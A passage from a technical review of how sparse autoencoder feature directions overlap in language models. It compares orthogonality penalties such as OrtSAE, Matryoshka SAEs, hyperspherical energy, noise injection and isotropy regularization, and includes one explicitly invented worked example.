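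6. Intervene on the model. Choose tokens where latent j is active and an overlapping latent i is not, and subtract (wᵢ · wⱼ)aⱼwᵢ from the activation. This removes most of the false reading of feature i that j causes. As a control, subtract an equally long vector in a random direction that has the same overlap with wⱼ. If the false reading was harming the model, its loss should fall more than in the control.

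The last step is necessary because none of the earlier ones shows how the model's later layers read the features. In the absorption study, deleting the "short" latent strongly affected the model's ability to name the word's first letter. When Chanin and colleagues first removed the part of the latent that lay along the "starts with S" direction, deleting the rest no longer had a significant effect. The overlap carried information the model used, so counting it as interference would have been wrong.

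This example applies the procedure to two layers, P and Q, of a model with 2,304 dimensions. The layers and all the numbers are invented. Each dictionary has 16,384 latents, and the ranges show the spread over five runs.

| Invented measurement | Layer P | Layer Q at equal L0 | Layer Q at equal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 100 | 100 | 160 |
| Unexplained variance | 15% | 22% | 15% |
| Mean squared overlap × d | 1.30 ± 0.05 | 2.10 ± 0.10 | 1.70 ± 0.08 |
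| The same for random directions with the activations' covariance | 1.10 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| ρ_mm | 0.31 ± 0.01 | 0.36 ± 0.01 | 0.32 ± 0.01 |
| Average cross-talk, relative to the mean squared strength of an active latent | 8.0% ± 0.5% | 8.3% ± 0.6% | 8.1% ± 0.6% |

At equal L0, layer Q's feature directions look much less evenly spread than layer P's, and the difference is far larger than the variation between runs. But Q's SAE also has a higher reconstruction error. At equal error, the gap in mean squared overlap halves, and ρ_mm is about the same for both layers. The remaining gap is 0.4, and random directions drawn from each layer's activation covariance show a gap of the same size, so the shape of the activations could account for all of it.

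The cross-talk is also about the same, which could happen if the overlapping latents at Q are mostly rare or if their contributions often cancel. Suppose the intervention then lowers the loss by 0.002 more than the control at both layers. One could conclude that Q's activations use the space less evenly, but not that Q has more interference. If the loss had fallen much more at Q, that would be evidence of more harmful interference there, despite the similar average cross-talk.

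## Training directions to spread out

Walker left open whether training should promote evenness. Experiments that promote it also test the uniformity assumption. If a network performs better after a penalty forces its directions apart, ordinary training had probably left them too uneven. If it performs worse, the unevenness was probably useful. This reasoning doesn't apply directly to SAEs, because a penalty on an SAE's decoder changes the estimate of a model's features, not the model itself.

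### Penalising overlap between decoder directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, added a penalty on close pairs of decoder directions to the usual SAE loss:

γ × average over i of (max over j ≠ i of wᵢ · wⱼ)²

The penalty for each latent depends only on its overlap with its nearest neighbour, so the penalty resembles a squared version of ρ_mm. The formula uses the largest signed overlap, so it does not penalise opposite directions. Searching all 65,536 latents at every step would be slow, so the researchers randomly divide them into eight groups and search within each group. The penalty therefore acts on any given close pair in about one step in eight.

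They compared OrtSAE with a BatchTopK SAE, which has the same architecture but no overlap penalty, and with a Matryoshka SAE, which nests small dictionaries inside larger ones so that broad and specific features get separate latents. The table gives their results for layer 20 of two models at an L0 of 70.

| Model | SAE | Explained variance | Overlap with nearest neighbour | Composition | Absorption | Removal of spurious cues |
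|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.354 | 0.490 | 0.220 | 0.308 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.148 | 0.349 | 0.015 | 0.385 |
| Gemma 2 2B | OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.112 | 0.340 | 0.095 | 0.322 |
| Llama 3 8B | BatchTopK | 0.769 | 0.327 | 0.461 | 0.148 | 0.103 |
| Llama 3 8B | Matryoshka | 0.722 | 0.149 | 0.323 | 0.022 | 0.191 |
| Llama 3 8B | OrtSAE | 0.762 | 0.107 | 0.316 | 0.070 | 0.151 |

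To measure composition, the researchers trained a second SAE to rebuild each of the first SAE's decoder directions from four of its own latents, and recorded how much of the variance it explained. A high value suggests the directions are mixtures of simpler ones. The last column shows how well deleting a few latents removes an irrelevant cue, such as gender in a classifier of professions.

The penalty cut the overlap with the nearest neighbour by about two thirds and more than halved absorption, while it reduced explained variance by less than one percentage point. In the main experiment, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, short descriptions predicted when the latents fire about as well as they did for the other SAEs. Scores for sparse probing and causal editing also barely changed.

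These figures are a problem for Walker's relative comparison. Two SAEs for the same layer, with the same L0 and nearly the same explained variance, differ threefold in how close their directions are to each other. The activations alone don't determine how evenly spread a dictionary's directions appear, and a modest change to the training loss can affect this more than a real difference between layers does.

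OrtSAE's directions are still no more evenly spread than random ones. For 65,536 random directions, the average overlap between a direction and its nearest neighbour is about 0.09 in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions and 0.07 in Llama 3 8B's 4,096. The penalty removed most of the clustering but did not produce the unusually even arrangement that Walker's assumption describes.

### Truer features or an imposed assumption

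Spreading the directions out almost automatically produces some of OrtSAE's gains. In the composition test, the second SAE has a quarter as many latents as the first. If the first SAE's directions were random, the second could copy one in four and rebuild little of the rest. It would score roughly 0.25, which is better than OrtSAE's score. The claim that OrtSAE finds 9% more distinct features has the same weakness. At layer 12, 9% of OrtSAE's directions had no overlap above 0.2 with any direction in the BatchTopK SAE, compared with 1.5% of BatchTopK's directions when checked against OrtSAE's, but practically every random direction would also pass that test.

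The fall in absorption is better evidence because absorption depends on when latents fire as well as where they point. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) analyzes a case that explains the fall. A general feature and a specific one have perpendicular directions, and whenever the specific feature is present with strength 1, the general one has strength c. The SAE is trained with a sparsity penalty on the total strength of its latents. That total is 1 + c with separate latents but only √(1 + c²) with a single latent that combines the two features. At c = 1, the totals are 2 and about 1.41.

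An overlap penalty discourages the combined latent because it overlaps with the general feature's latent by c/√(1 + c²). If the penalty is larger than the reduction in sparsity loss from using the combined latent, the SAE has a lower total loss with the two true directions.

The argument depends on the true directions being perpendicular. Suppose two features overlap by 0.6, and a strong penalty forces their latents to be perpendicular. If both latents turn by the same amount, each ends up 18° from its feature. When only the first feature is present, the first latent alone misses 10% of the activation's squared length. The SAE can still rebuild the activation exactly by also activating the second latent at a third of the first one's strength, but the second latent then fires when its feature is absent.

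Overlaps of this kind are plausible, since Prieto and colleagues found related words close together in networks whose features they knew. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) reports an argument for the penalty that Demian Till made in 2024. Till argued that there are infinitely many ways to decompose an activation into directions, so an SAE that doesn't enforce near-orthogonality may miss the true ones. He is right that reconstruction doesn't single out one decomposition, but this only shows that the SAE needs some further assumption. Near-orthogonality helps only if the model's features are nearly orthogonal.

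The Matryoshka SAE's directions are somewhat closer together than OrtSAE's, but it has much less absorption and is better at removing spurious cues. A dictionary with more evenly spread directions is therefore not always better, even on the tests that the penalty improves. Testing whether OrtSAE recovers truer features would require training it on artificial activations built from known directions, some of which overlap.

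### Penalties that don't treat every pair alike

Even without a separate penalty, training tends to push apart latents that are active together, as Costa and Tolooshams showed for SAEs that use the same unit vectors for reading and writing. If such an SAE has no bias and only latents i and j are active on a token, a gradient step of size η lowers their squared overlap by about

4η(wᵢ · wⱼ)² ‖aᵢwᵢ − aⱼwⱼ‖².

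A bias term in the SAE can cancel the average cross-talk instead, which reduces the need to move the directions. OrtSAE penalizes close pairs of directions even if their latents never fire together, so it also separates directions whose overlap causes little interference.

*MetaSAEs* (2026) similarly objects to penalising all pairs alike. It trains a second SAE alongside the first and penalises latents whose directions the second SAE can rebuild from a few parts. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) penalises overlap between the encoder direction of one broad latent and the decoder direction of another. This penalty targets false readings rather than overlap between written directions, and the paper reports that it leaves far fewer latents that never fire.

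*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) changes the SAE to choose latents one at a time, subtracting each latent's contribution from the activation before picking the next to explain what remains. Features at different levels of a hierarchy can then be nearly perpendicular while features at the same level overlap. This method's assumption is weaker than Walker's and allows for families of related concepts.

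Directions can also spread out when a penalty is meant to do something else. *C²R* (2026) encourages an SAE to represent different samples consistently. On Gemma 2 2B and a model with about 8 billion parameters, this gave the lowest absorption and the lowest average overlap between nearest neighbours among the methods compared, and the SAE still reconstructed activations well. So some of the overlap in ordinary dictionaries is probably a by-product of absorption and splitting.

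### Fitting the language model to spread-out directions

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, changed the language model as well as the SAE. They started with a trained SAE for Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 latents, of which 20 are active per token, and trained it further with the penalty

λ Σ_{i<j} (wᵢ · wⱼ)²,

which they computed on 1,024 random latents at each step. They then froze the decoder, inserted the SAE after layer 13 of 26, and adjusted the model's attention weights and the rest of the SAE. The later layers receive only the SAE's reconstruction, so at that point the decoder directions really are the directions in which the model writes its features. This makes the experiment a much more direct test of the assumption than OrtSAE.

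The team used a collection of mathematical problems for both stages and compared three penalty strengths with no penalty. Overlap fell steadily as the penalty strength λ rose from zero. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, did not differ significantly between the four models. The model needed neither the extra overlap nor the extra evenness for this task, at least after it had adapted. A broader test might give a different result, because mathematical problems use only a small part of what a language model represents.

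The penalty made the model easier to edit. Miller and colleagues found 12 latents for male first names and swapped one for another while the model solved 30 problems, which gave 3,960 combinations. The new name appeared in the answer 74.9% of the time with the strongest penalty and 62.2% without a penalty. In another test, they replaced "Mike" with a latent for aquariums, and the model wrote about "Aquaman" but still found the right answer.

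The evidence that the edits also disturbed less of the remaining text is weaker. With the strongest penalty, the edited answer kept 77.3% of the original's tokens in order, compared with 76.3% without a penalty. With the two milder penalties, it kept 74.6% and 73.0%, so the benefit did not grow steadily with evenness. The edits were also easy in one respect, because changing a person's name doesn't change the arithmetic.

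Miller and colleagues derive a bound on how far the effect of an edit can stray from the intended effect. If the model reads features with a tied linear readout, and its active features are independent with mean zero, the bound is proportional to

(N − 1) μ (Kσ² + δ²),

where μ is the mean squared overlap, K is the number of active features, σ² is their variance and δ is the size of the edit. With 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions, the best possible arrangement lowers this bound by only 3.5% relative to random directions. Any large improvement must come from removing clusters rather than from spreading the directions more evenly than chance.

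The fact that evenly spread directions make edits work better is no reason to expect ordinary training to produce them. Pretraining optimizes a model to predict text, and swapping its features afterwards doesn't affect the loss it was trained on.

### Spreading a network's weight vectors

Researchers tried spreading out weight vectors well before they trained SAEs on language models. In 2018, Liu, Lin and colleagues added hyperspherical energy to the loss of image classifiers. For a layer with N weight vectors, the extra term is λ times the energy divided by N(N − 1), with s = 2 in most of their experiments. In hidden layers, they also tried the half-space form, which penalises opposite vectors as well. They kept the ordinary form for the output layer, where opposite vectors for two classes aren't redundant.

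The table gives error rates on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, for a nine-layer network at three widths.

| Filters in the three stages | No penalty | Energy penalty | Half-space penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16, 32, 64 | 47.7% | 36.8% | 35.2% |
| 64, 128, 256 | 28.1% | 26.8% | 26.0% |
| 256, 512, 1,024 | 25.5% | 23.1% | 21.8% |

On the much larger ImageNet dataset, the half-space penalty lowered the error by about 0.5 percentage points, compared with about 0.3 for the older penalty ‖WᵀW − I‖. In face recognition, the gains were largest when the original loss separated different people's faces only weakly.

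These gains suggest that ordinary training left the weight vectors needlessly similar. They are weaker evidence about features in superposition, because these filters weren't crowded. A 3 × 3 filter that reads 128 channels has 1,152 weights, so 256 such filters could all be perpendicular, and similar ones waste capacity. The penalty also seems to have made training easier, since a 15-layer network failed to converge without it and reached an error of 26.9% with it. An improvement from easier training doesn't show that the final arrangement of the weight vectors itself lowered the loss.

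In another experiment, Liu, Lin and colleagues discarded 98% of the images of the digit 0 from a training set of handwritten digits. Without the energy penalty, the network largely failed to recognise 0, and its weight vector for 0 pointed towards another digit's. This overlap resembles the crowding of rare features in the small networks of Liu, Liu and Gore. Adding the penalty separated the two vectors and raised accuracy on the full test set from 88.5% to 98%. The gain would have been much smaller if 0 had been as rare in the test set as in training.

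Later work built on this idea. *Learning with Hyperspherical Uniformity* (2021) proposed several other measures of evenness to optimise. Liu, Yu and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with a loss that spreads classes apart and pulls each class's activations together, and reported good generalisation and robustness.

### Isolating one feature with noise

In the tied ReLU autoencoder, the weight columns are the feature directions. Selective orthogonalisation via noise injection (SONI) is a fine-tuning method that is meant to isolate one of these directions without adding a term to the loss. It adds random noise to h along the chosen direction t. Noise of size ε changes the reading of feature i by ε(Wᵢ · t), so readings of features that overlap with t become less accurate. Before the ReLU, the expected squared error rises in proportion to (Wᵢ · t)², so the noise implicitly penalises squared overlap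 with t. The method adds no noise when h is perpendicular to t or points exactly along it.

In a network with five features in two dimensions, the directions formed a pentagon before fine-tuning to isolate one feature. Afterwards, that feature was perpendicular to two others, and the network no longer represented the remaining two. Elimadi's networks also became less crowded by representing fewer features.

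The method also worked in networks with up to 1,600 features, with little increase in error. It failed when more than about one feature was active per input, because the noise then disrupted the chosen feature as well as its neighbours. SAEs usually find dozens of active features per token in a language model, so the method is unlikely to work on language models without changes.

### Spreading or concentrating activations

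Evenness is a standard training goal for the outputs of networks that learn without labels. In contrastive learning, a network sees two altered copies of an image and learns to give them similar output vectors, while keeping the vectors of different images apart. Wang and Isola replaced the usual loss with a weighted sum of two terms:

- the average of ‖z − z′‖^α over the output vectors of matching copies, which brings them together;
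- the Gaussian potential over random pairs of outputs, which spreads the outputs over the sphere.

Training with these two terms worked as well as the usual contrastive loss or better in later tasks such as classification. The second term, which rewards even spread, isn't enough alone, because a network could spread its outputs evenly regardless of what the images show. The result supports even spread in combination with a term that ties each output's position to the image's content. It also concerns output vectors, one per image, rather than feature directions. Outputs can be evenly spread when feature directions aren't, just as activations can be isotropic when feature directions aren't evenly spread.

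For language models, there is evidence in the opposite direction. Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, fine-tuned models with the loss

task loss + λ(1 − IsoScore*),

where IsoScore* is a version of IsoScore that works during training and is highest when the activations vary equally in every dimension. A positive λ makes the activations more isotropic, and a negative λ makes them less so. The score covers token vectors from all layers together. A training batch may contain only about 700 of these vectors in 768 dimensions, too few to estimate the variance in every direction. Rudman and Eickhoff therefore blend each batch's covariance with one they calculated from 250,000 vectors before training. Without this step, performance could drop by about 6%.

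"Stable Anisotropic Regularization" found that making activations less isotropic improved performance on most of the tasks and models it tested. This contradicts the common view that language models benefit from isotropy, and suggests that some of the unevenness in their activations is useful. One possible reason is that a task with few labels needs only a few directions, so a model can do well by concentrating its variance in them. Pretraining has to support a much wider range of predictions, so it might not benefit from concentrating variance this way.
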